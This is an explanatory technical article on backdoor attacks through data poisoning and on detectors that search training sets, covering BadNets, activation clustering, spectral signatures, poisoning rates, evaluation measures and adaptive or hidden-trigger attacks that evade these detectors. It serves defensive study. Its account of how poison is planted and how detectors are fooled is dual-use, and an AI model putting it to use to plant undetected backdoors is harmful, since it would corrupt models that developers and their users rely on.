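# Detecting backdoors by searching the training set: methods, adaptive attacks and use in safety standards

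## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model by altering a small part of its training data. This is called data poisoning, and each inserted or altered example is a poisoned example. The trained model responds normally to normal inputs but gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present.

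Research on backdoor poisoning began to grow quickly in 2017, with attacks on image classifiers. Since 2018, researchers have also built detectors that search a training set for poisoned examples, mostly by looking for a separate group among examples with the same label. AI safety and security standards now list data poisoning among the threats a developer should address.

### A stop sign with a sticker

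In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, which became the field's usual example of a backdoor. They started with 8,612 American road images showing stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign in the copies, labelled the copies as speed limits and trained a network on the enlarged set.

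The network learned to respond to the yellow square through training, which adjusts a network's internal weights until its answers match the labels. The square distinguished the mislabelled copies from ordinary stop signs, so associating it with "speed limit" was an easy way to fit the poisoned labels while still getting the ordinary signs right. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. The figure was 94.2% for a small picture of a bomb and 93.7% for a flower. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

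Developers normally check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on test images kept out of training. Those images contain no yellow squares, so they don't trigger the backdoor. The poisoned network scored 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the same network trained on clean data. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that test accuracy alone cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

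The average masked a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. But a developer in this position has no clean version of the model to compare with, and a classifier can be weak on one class for many reasons unrelated to an attack. When Gu and colleagues ran a similar attack on handwritten digits, errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

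Older poisoning attacks were easier to notice because they aimed to make the whole model worse. Ordinary performance metrics usually reveal that kind of attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Who controls what

Gu and colleagues were worried about customers who pay someone else to train a model, so their attacker ran the entire training process. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes the stop-sign attack with an honest trainer instead. Here the attacker can alter a fraction of the training examples, including their labels, but not the training process or the finished model. This attacker could be a malicious crowdworker, a dishonest data curator or anyone who has compromised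 one of the developer's data sources.

This division of control is the threat model for searching a training set, and *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a current statement of it. The attacker contributes some of the data. The defender holds the whole training set, chooses the architecture and trains the network, but does not know whether poison is present, how much there is, what the trigger looks like, or which label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive (the target class). The attacker may know much more. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm.

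Some detectors also need a clean reference set, a small set of examples verified to be free of poison. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class. Someone has to verify even a set that small, and Chen and colleagues cite not needing one as an advantage of their method.

After poisoning the data, the attacker must also get the trigger into the deployed model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Adding the trigger is trivial when it is a sticker on a road sign, but if it is a faint pattern spread over a digital image, the attacker needs access to the image file.

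Vassilev and colleagues also list real poisoning incidents. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. These incidents are evidence that outsiders can reach the data a model learns from, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has used that access to plant a backdoor, because none of the accounts describes a trigger.

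*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) divides defences into those that search the training set, those that inspect the finished model and those that screen inputs while the model is in use. Inspecting a model can mean, for example, trying to reconstruct a small pattern that reliably flips its answers. Screening inputs means rejecting or cleaning a suspicious image before the model classifies it, which has to happen very fast in a moving car. A customer who receives only the finished model can only inspect it or screen its inputs. Searching the training set requires access to it, which usually only the developer has, but it lets the developer delete the poisoned examples and train a new model without them.

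### Why detectors look inside the network

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another, called the image's representation at that layer (also known as its activations, features or latent vector). Early layers tend to detect edges and patches of colour, while later ones detect the more abstract patterns that the final label depends on. To search a training set, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples, then runs every training example through it and examines the representations.

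Examining a trained network's internal representations is useful because a trigger is hard to find in raw pixels. Two clean photographs of birds differ in almost every pixel, while a trigger can be as small as one pixel. Tran and colleagues argue that training encourages the network to amplify the trigger's signal, since the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label, and that poisoned examples therefore stand apart by the later layers. Chen and colleagues argue that the representations should differ because the network labels a real speed-limit sign based on the features of such signs, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label based on stop-sign features combined with a sticker. Gu and colleagues had already found groups of neurons in a late layer of one of their traffic-sign networks that responded only when the trigger was present.

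Chen and colleagues tested the claim on handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned. They divided the images of each class into two groups, once by raw pixels and once by the representation in the last hidden layer, and checked how well the groups matched the true division into clean and poisoned. Pixels gave 58.6% accuracy, when a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 90%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, was 15.8%. With representations, both figures were above 99.9%. Accuracy with pixels rose to 90.8% when a third of each class was poisoned, so raw data can reveal an attack that poisons a large share of the examples, at least on images as simple as these. Tran and colleagues also tried their own method on the raw pixels of colour photographs and found the signal too weak.

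Chen and colleagues also poisoned a classifier of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. A text search would find that string in seconds, but only if the defender already knew to look for it. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the raw-data comparison on the reviews, so the argument for using representations is weaker for text and relies on the results with digits.

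All of this assumes latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of a class form distinct groups in the representation. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the detector, can break this assumption by using poisoned examples whose representations mix with the clean ones. Chen and colleagues expected this to be difficult because the attacker would not control the architecture or the training settings. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) cites adaptive attacks that succeed by breaking latent separability. A detector's score against non-adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against adaptive ones.

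### Labels and poisoning rates

The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack (Guo and colleagues use the term "corrupted-label"), meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at a poisoned image will see a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. In the traffic example, the attacker would put yellow squares on pictures of real speed-limit signs, leave them labelled as speed limits, and later put a square on a stop sign. This suits cases where the attacker supplies data but someone else labels it, as when antivirus software labels files that anyone may submit.

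Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out, and Vassilev and colleagues note that they typically need more poisoned examples. A network can recognise a speed-limit sign without the square, so it is less likely to learn to rely on the square. An attacker can distort the poisoned images so that their natural features become less useful and the network relies more on the trigger. Yang and colleagues include this method in their tests.

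The poisoning rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, either in the whole training set or within a single class, and the two figures can differ widely. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. If an attacker adds a trigger to 500 bird pictures without changing their labels, the poisoning rate is 1% in the whole set and 10% in the bird class. If the attacker instead adds the trigger to 500 aeroplane pictures and relabels them as birds, the rate in the whole set is still 1%, but the bird class grows to 5,500 images and the rate within it is 9.1%. The gap widens with more classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of 100 classes, so poisoning 10% of one class takes 50 images, or 0.1% of the set.

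A poisoning rate can therefore mislead badly if readers don't know what it is a percentage of. Tran and colleagues use 5% to mean 5% of the 5,000 images in a class, which is 250 images. One of the clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues test on the same dataset also has a rate of 5%, but of the whole set, which is 2,500 images, or half of the target class.

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs varies just as widely. Chen and colleagues could not plant their stop-sign backdoor by poisoning 10% or less of the target class. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on a face-recognition system that used black-framed glasses as the trigger and succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned example in 10,000 across the whole training set.

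### Measuring a detector

An experiment by Tran and colleagues illustrates four measures that recur in the literature. They added 250 poisoned images, mislabelled as birds, to the CIFAR-10 training set. Their detector scored every image by how unusual it was within its class and discarded the 375 highest-scoring images in each of the ten classes. They then retrained the network on the remaining images, which included 57 of the poisoned ones.

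| Measure | What it is | Result in this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of poisoned examples that the detector flags | 193 of 250, or 77.2% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean examples that the detector flags | 3,557 of 50,000, or 7.1% |
| Attack success rate after retraining | Share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class | 2.0% (74.2% before removal) |
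| Clean accuracy after retraining | Share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly | 92.6% (92.3% before removal) |

Tran and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate, but it can be calculated from their rule for discarding images. The rule discarded 3,750 images, of which 193 were poisoned, so it removed about 18 clean images for each poisoned one. Within the bird class alone, the false-positive rate was only 3.6%, so a false-positive rate, like a poisoning rate, needs to be reported with its denominator.

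The detector missed almost a quarter of the poisoned images, but the 57 that remained were too few to sustain the backdoor. A mediocre detection rate can therefore be enough, depending on how little poison the attack needs. The attack success rate should also be compared with how often a network trained on clean data assigns the same triggered images to the target class by ordinary error. For the bird class, that baseline was 1.2%, so the 2.0% measured after retraining means that almost none of the backdoor's effect remained. In another run, with cats as the target class, the baseline was 8.0%, so a rate of 8.3% after removal meant that the backdoor was gone.

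Papers use different names for these measures. The detection rate is often called the true positive rate, and *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) calls it the elimination rate and the false-positive rate the sacrifice rate. Guo and colleagues use the true negative rate, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Gao and colleagues use "clean data accuracy" for the last measure in the table. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for the detector itself, and a reader can't convert either figure into a detection rate without also knowing how many examples the detector wrongly flagged.

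## Activation clustering: splitting each class into two groups

Chen and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, published activation clustering in November 2018 and released it in IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The method relies directly on latent separability. It splits each class's examples into two groups by their representations, and the defender then checks whether either group looks like poison.

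### From a training set to two clusters

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data and records each training example's representation in the last hidden layer. Chen and colleagues found that using only this layer improved detection on handwritten digits, probably because the early layers mostly add noise.

Next, the defender sorts the representations by label and examines one class at a time. A stop sign that the attacker has labelled as a speed limit is therefore among the speed limit signs, and the defender has to find it there.

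A representation can contain a very large number of values, and distances become less informative as that number grows because near and far points become about equally distant. Chen and colleagues therefore use independent component analysis to reduce each representation to ten components that vary as independently of one another as possible. This worked better than the more common principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Using six or fourteen components gave roughly the same results.

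The last step is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm starts with two provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best in speed and accuracy.

K-means with k = 2 splits every class into two clusters, whether or not the class contains poisoned examples. The defender therefore needs a further test to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues propose three.

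### Retraining, cluster size and silhouette score

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new network on everything else and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the cluster held the poison, the new network never learned the backdoor, so it should classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, whatever its label. If the cluster was clean, the new network should predict most of the given labels. The score is l/p, where l is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their given label and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as clean if the score is above a threshold, one by default, and as poisoned if it is below.

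Suppose the defender removes 500 images labelled as birds, and the retrained network classifies 20 of them as birds and 450 as aeroplanes. The score is 20/450, or about 0.04, so the cluster is poison, and the attacker probably made it from aeroplane pictures. The drawback is the amount of computation that retraining takes. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) counts two retrainings per class, which means 20 for a ten-class problem and 2,000 for a thousand-class one.

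Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes no retraining. According to *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), k-means tends to split a clean class into equal halves because the class forms one homogeneous cluster, so an uneven split suggests poisoning. The defender estimates the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned and treats any cluster smaller than that as poisoned.

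If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 clean ones, the poison makes up 9.1% of the enlarged class. If k-means separates the two groups perfectly, a defender who removes any cluster smaller than 15% of the class deletes all 500 poisoned images and no clean ones. With a limit of 5%, the defender would treat the poisoned cluster as clean.

Without the attack, k-means might split the 5,000 clean images into 2,500 and 2,500, or into 3,500 and 1,500, the most uneven split Chen and colleagues saw in a clean class. A limit of 15% raises no alarm in either case, but a limit of 35% could lose the defender 1,500 good images. The limit must therefore be above the poisoned share of the class and below the smaller share of a clean split, and the defender knows neither figure for certain. Guo and colleagues give 30% of the class as the highest usable limit. An attacker who added 2,200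 images to this class instead of 500 would exceed it, though in CIFAR-10 those images would be only 4.2% of the whole training set.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the score for the class is the average over its examples. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and much lower when the clustering has split a single group in half.

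Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, which is low for a score that can reach 1. An example that scores 0.15 is, on average, only about 18% farther from the other cluster than from its own. If a class scores above the threshold, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison, assuming that the attacker poisoned less than half of the class.

### Results on digits, traffic signs and film reviews

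Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), LISA (American traffic signs, grouped into five classes) and film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes. On MNIST, the trigger was a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner. The attack relabelled each digit as the next one up, and nines as zeros, so every class was a target.

They also looked for cases where k-means might fail. A class with several distinct sub-groups might split along its natural divisions, leaving the poison mixed in with clean examples. Poison from several source classes might split by source. To test this, they merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class, called 7+, and poisoned it with other digits. They also used both stop signs and speed limits to poison the warning signs, a varied class that includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights.

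| Data | Source of the poison | Target class | Poisoning rate in the target class | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Each digit | Next digit up | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| LISA | Stop signs | Speed limits | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | 6 | 7+ | Not reported | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| MNIST | 4, 5 and 6 | 7+ | 15% | 99.90% | 99.68% |
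| MNIST | 7+ | 0 | Not reported | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| MNIST | 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | Not reported | 99.97% | 99.90% |
| LISA | Stop signs and speed limits | Warning signs | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Results on MNIST were nearly identical with 15% and 33% poison. It is not always clear what the poison rates are percentages of. Chen and colleagues describe the LISA rates in one place as shares of the stop-sign class, but the cluster sizes they report for the 15% attack fit a share of the speed-limit class. In the film reviews, the clusters held 4,798 and 479 reviews, almost the same proportions as in the worked example. The smaller cluster is 10% as large as the larger one but makes up 9.1% of the class.

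They explain the results with mixed classes by arguing that a network learns only the distinctions its labels require. It must distinguish sixes from sevens, so its representation of a six with a trigger stays close to those of other sixes. When sevens, eights and nines share a label, the network doesn't need to separate them. A plot of the 7+ class supports this explanation, with the poisoned digits near clean fours, fives and sixes, and the sevens, eights and nines mixed together.

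Clustering separated poisoned from clean samples almost perfectly. To find out which test best identifies the poisoned cluster, Chen and colleagues applied all three to a poisoned and a clean version of each of ten classes.

| Test | Poisoned versions | Clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.54 to 315.5 |
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
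| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

Only exclusionary reclassification separated poisoned from clean classes by a comfortable margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best automatic test. The size test could also separate them in principle, but the smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning-sign class and 30% of each of two clean digit classes, so a limit that classified all ten classes correctly would have to fall between those two figures.

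The silhouette scores of clean and poisoned classes overlap. A threshold of 0.10 would have raised false alarms on three of the ten clean classes, and a threshold of 0.15 would have missed three of the ten poisoned ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Chen and colleagues suggest using trusted clean data to set a better threshold, but the method would then need a clean reference set after all.

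A defender who knows the source class can also relabel the poisoned examples correctly and continue training, which takes less computation than deleting them and retraining from scratch. On MNIST, the continued training took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full data for retraining. With 33% poison, error rates on clean and poisoned data together fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

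These results are strong, but the problems were fairly easy. The triggers were conspicuous, there were few classes, and nobody tried to evade the method. It did much worse in later tests against adaptive attacks.

### When a clean class has natural sub-groups

The size and silhouette tests can both wrongly flag a clean class that isn't one homogeneous group. For example, 500 of the 5,000 pictures in a bird class might show ostriches on dry grass, and the rest small birds on branches. If k-means separates the ostriches, the smaller cluster holds 10% of the class and is flagged as poisoned under a 15% limit. The silhouette score may also be high, because the class contains two distinct groups.

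Exclusionary reclassification is safer here but can still fail, since a network trained without ostriches may classify them as something else. When Chen and colleagues removed one cluster of clean fives, the new network classified only 57% of them as fives, which hints at this problem. The score was still 9.4 because the errors were spread over several other digits. A sub-group that mostly resembled one other class, as ostriches might resemble deer, could push the score below one.

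Xiang and colleagues trained networks of four designs on clean CIFAR-10 images and recorded the highest silhouette score of any class for each design. The scores were 0.52, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.23, all above the suggested threshold, so all four designs would have produced false alarms. For the design with the highest score, they raised the threshold to 0.52 to avoid false alarms, but the test then missed more than half of their attacks.

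Natural sub-groups within a class can also prevent clustering from separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. Xiang and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000 clean ones, using a chessboard pattern too faint to notice as the trigger. They assumed that the defender already knew the target class and only had to remove the smaller cluster. With a wide version of a standard image network, the smaller cluster contained 88.4% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. With a compact version of the same network, it contained 30.6% of the poisoned images and 45.0% of the clean ones.

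The proposed explanation is that the poisoned representations in the compact network lay close to the clean ones, so k-means split the class along its larger natural division. The smaller cluster contained about 153 poisoned and 2,250 clean images, or 44% of the class. This looks like the even split of a clean class, so the size test would not have flagged it. Deleting the cluster and retraining still left an attack success rate of 99.3%.

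Because an alarm may be false, Chen and colleagues suggest summarizing the cluster so that a person can check it quickly before deleting anything. For images, the summary is a mosaic of thumbnails showing every image in the cluster, plus the average of those images. The mosaic for the poisoned speed-limit cluster plainly shows stop signs with sticky notes. In the class of zeros, the average of the poisoned cluster looks like a nine.

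For text, the paper uses latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. In the larger cluster of negative reviews, typical words included "bad" and "dull". In the smaller one, the attacker's signature came first in both topics, alongside "good" and "fun". A reader who opened a few of these reviews would find that they were positive but labelled as negative.

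A reviewer looking at the ostriches would see correctly labelled birds and dismiss the alarm. But the same reasoning could lead a reviewer to dismiss a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images are also correctly labelled and only the trigger reveals them. A mosaic of small pictures is unlikely to show a trigger as faint as the chessboard pattern. Summaries are therefore most useful against dirty-label attacks, and they help with a cluster that no test has flagged only if someone reviews every class.

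### Backdoor patterns that nobody planted

A network can also respond to a trigger that no attacker put in its training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for such natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class.

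Tao and colleagues then applied activation clustering to image classifiers with natural backdoors. For each label, they computed the silhouette score of a set of clean images and of a set that also contained images with the natural trigger. The scores of the two sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. They attribute this to the triggers exploiting features the network learned from ordinary data, so the triggered images did not form a separate group.

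The triggered images were test images and the training data contained nothing to delete, so this was not a search for poison in a training set. Still, the result means that a silhouette score, high or low, is poor evidence of whether a set contains working triggers.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) is closer to the original task. Its poisoned training sets use everyday objects that already appear in the photographs, such as jeans, wheels and chairs, as triggers. Across six such datasets, activation clustering identified an average of only 9.7% of the poisoned images.

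## Spectral signatures: finding the direction in which poisoned examples stand out

With activation clustering, the defender has to work out whether a split is meaningful. In the same month, November 2018, Tran and colleagues published a detector that instead ranks the examples in each class by how unusual they are, measured by their distance from the class average along one particular direction.

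The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that someone may have partly corrupted. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, explains that the search has to cover directions as well as individual numbers because an attacker can spread a change thinly over a whole representation. Checking the numbers one at a time then reveals little. Suppose a representation has 64 numbers that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises each by 1. In any single number, the poisoned examples overlap heavily with the clean ones. Along the direction that combines all 64 equally, the means of the two groups are 8 standard deviations apart, because √64 = 8.

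### Covariance and the top singular vector

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For representations, which contain many numbers, the equivalent is a covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each number and a measure of how each pair of numbers varies together. This matrix is enough to calculate the variance along any direction.

If each example is a point, a class forms a cloud. The top singular vector is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the top singular value measures how long it is. A group of poisoned examples some distance from the rest stretches the cloud in its direction. If it stretches the cloud enough, that direction becomes the top singular vector.

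For example, a class might contain 5,000 clean examples with a variance of 1 in every direction, and 500 poisoned ones with the same spread but a centre 10 units away. The variance of the whole class is then about 9.3 along the line between the two centres and still 1 in every direction at right angles to it, so the top singular vector lies along that line. The class average is 0.9 units from the clean centre and 9.1 units from the poisoned one, so the poisoned examples lie much farther from the average than the clean ones.

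The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record each training example's representation at one of the later layers.
2. Take all the examples with one label, average their representations and subtract the average from each.
3. Find the top singular vector of these centred representations.
4. Project each centred representation onto that vector, which gives its position along the direction, and square the result. This is the example's score.
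5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks the class might contain.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on what remains.

Squaring is necessary because the poisoned examples may lie on either side of the average. In the example above, the average score is about 84 for poisoned examples and 1.8 for clean ones.

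Tran and colleagues tried two simpler scores, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction. Both worked less well, because the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, which has to be below one half. Let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Their Lemma 3.1 states that the groups are separable if

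‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

"Separable" means that there is a cutoff with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples scoring above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples scoring below it. This allows substantial overlap. In a class of 5,000 with 500 poisoned examples, nearly 450 clean ones could score above the cutoff. In the worst case, a defender who removed the 750 highest-scoring examples might catch only about 300 of the 500 poisoned ones.

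The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, which is

(1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ,

where Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariances of the clean and poisoned groups. The first two terms are a weighted average of the spread within each group, so together they contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term exists only because the groups have different centres. It adds a variance of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the centres and nothing at right angles to it.

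If the centres are far enough apart, this added term outweighs the ordinary spread, and the top singular vector points roughly along the line between them. Under the lemma's condition, at least two-thirds of the squared distance between the centres lies along this vector, so the centres are at least 2σ/√ε apart in that direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most a share ε of either group can lie more than σ/√ε from its own centre in that direction, so at most that share can be closer to the other group's centre.

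Taking the square root of the condition gives the distance needed, which is about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. The distance must be larger for smaller attacks because fewer poisoned examples add less variance at any given distance. If they add too little, the top singular vector follows some natural variation in the class instead, such as the difference between close-up and distant birds. A later detector, SPECTRE, is designed to correct for this by estimating the covariance of the clean data.

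These distances apply to idealised distributions. For an actual training set, Tran and colleagues prove a version with 10 in place of 6, which raises the distance to 31.6σ when 1% of the examples are poisoned. This version also requires that less than a quarter of the examples be poisoned, and it needs more examples as the size of the representation grows.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work when the groups are much closer together. One reason is that Chebyshev's inequality covers even very awkward distributions. At ε = 10%, it allows up to 10% of a group to lie more than 3.2σ from its centre, whereas only about 0.2% of a normal distribution lies that far out.

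One experiment suggests that poisoned images can stand out at a smaller distance from the clean ones than the lemma requires. Adding poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class moved the average representation by 6.194. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, the average moves one-eleventh of the way towards the poisoned centre, so the clean and poisoned centres were about 68 apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the distance was roughly 4σ, assuming that the poisoned images were no more spread out than the clean ones. The lemma requires 8.1σ at this poisoning rate, yet a plot of the scores for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images shows a clear separation.

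### Results on CIFAR-10

In the same experiment, adding the poisoned aeroplanes raised the top singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, but raised the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised its top value from 1,017 to 1,884.

Tran and colleagues then ran 18 attacks on a residual network, a standard design for image classification. The triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes in various colours and positions. They ran each attack twice, adding 250 poisoned images to the target class and then 500. The run with 57 poisoned images left, described earlier, was the worst of all 36. With 250 images, the detector did best where the backdoor was strongest:

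| Attack success rate before removal | Number of attacks | Poisoned images left, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 1 | 57 |
| 83.3% | 1 | 24 |
| 87.8% to 89.8% | 4 | 1, 7, 10 and 14 |
| 95.1% or more | 12 | 0 or 1 |

This pattern fits the paper's argument that training amplifies the trigger's signal. When the network learns a trigger poorly, the detector misses more of the poisoned images, but the backdoor is also weaker. In runs with 500 poisoned images, the detector left at most 7 in the training set. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Results were similar for a second network design, VGG, with at most 23 of 500 poisoned images left.

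Poisoned examples should be harder to detect in a varied class, because σ is larger and the same distance between centres separates the two groups less clearly. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". In eight runs they poisoned this class with cars, and the detector removed every poisoned image. In eight more runs they labelled poisoned pets as cars, and the detector left at most 6 poisoned images. Attack success after retraining was 0.3% or less in all sixteen runs. Cats and dogs look fairly similar, though, so this is a mild test of a mixed class.

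### Guessing how much poison there is

The number of examples to remove depends on a poisoning rate that the defender doesn't know. Suppose the defender allows for 250 poisoned images in a class and the attacker has added 500. The method removes 375 images, so at least 125 poisoned ones remain even if the ranking is perfect. The experiments don't show whether 125 would be enough for a backdoor, since 57 were not and 250 usually were.

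Overestimating the number of poisoned examples wastes clean data, because the method removes examples from every class, whether or not that class is poisoned. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images per class in a clean copy of CIFAR-10 discards 7,500 clean images, or 15% of the training set. The method also cannot identify a training set as clean.

On CIFAR-10, these removals reduce accuracy very little. The networks retrained after the larger removals scored between 92.4% and 93.0% on clean test images, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on the full clean set. But in a clean class, the top singular vector follows the largest natural variation, so the examples at its extremes get the highest scores and are removed first. If the bird class contains a few hundred ostriches, the method could remove most of them while barely changing average accuracy.

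The ranking itself fails when poisoned examples make up about half of the class. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested the score on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. Tamang measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Poisoning rate in the whole set | Poisoning rate in the target class | AUROC | Best possible AUROC |
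|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated from the set-up. Tamang ranks images within each class and compares the ranks across classes, so the top-ranked images in clean classes count against the detector even if it orders the target class perfectly. Allowing for that, the score worked well at the two lower rates and failed at the highest, where the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. Activation clustering, with a limit of 35% on the size of a suspicious cluster, flagged nothing in the same runs.

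Tamang does not explain why the spectral score collapses, but the way the score is computed suggests a reason. When half of the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and poisoned centres. The two centres are then equally far from the average on opposite sides, and squaring the projections removes the sign that shows which side each is on. The two groups can therefore receive the same scores even when they are well separated, which is why the lemma requires ε to be below one half. Reaching that share took 5,000 relabelled images in CIFAR-10, but in CIFAR-100 it would take only 500, or 1% of the training set.

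### An attack that hides the trigger

All of these attacks put a visible trigger on a mislabelled image. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020, first released in 2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash designed poisoned images that have correct labels and contain no trigger.

The attacker starts with an ordinary picture from the target class and a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. An optimiser then adjusts the target picture until its representation is as close as possible to that of the triggered picture. No pixel value may change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the result still looks like the original. When the developer trains on these pictures, the network learns to associate that region of the representation with the target class. When the attacker later pastes the trigger on a new picture, its representation falls in the same region.

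Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of classes from the ImageNet photo collection. For each pair, they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class and trained a classifier to tell the two classes apart. The classifier was 98.2% accurate on clean images but only 43.7% accurate on images from the other class with the trigger added. A clean model was 98.7% accurate on those triggered images.

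They then applied spectral signatures and gave the detector the label of the class that contained the poison. It removed 135 of the 900 images in that class. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 was poisoned. In the other two, it found 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15, so the detector did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. Most of the poisoned images in those pairs must have been closer to the class average along the top singular vector than many of the clean ones.

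The test differs from the original setting in a way that favours the attacker. Saha and colleagues froze every layer of an already trained network except the last, so the representations could not change in response to the poison and training could not amplify the trigger's signal. The attacker also knew exactly which representation to imitate. In a separate experiment, training three layers instead of one weakened the attack, raising accuracy on triggered images from 50.4% to 64.6%, but Saha and colleagues did not run the detector on that version. They also do not report how well the detector works on ordinary visible triggers in the frozen network, so the hidden trigger may not be the only cause of the failure.

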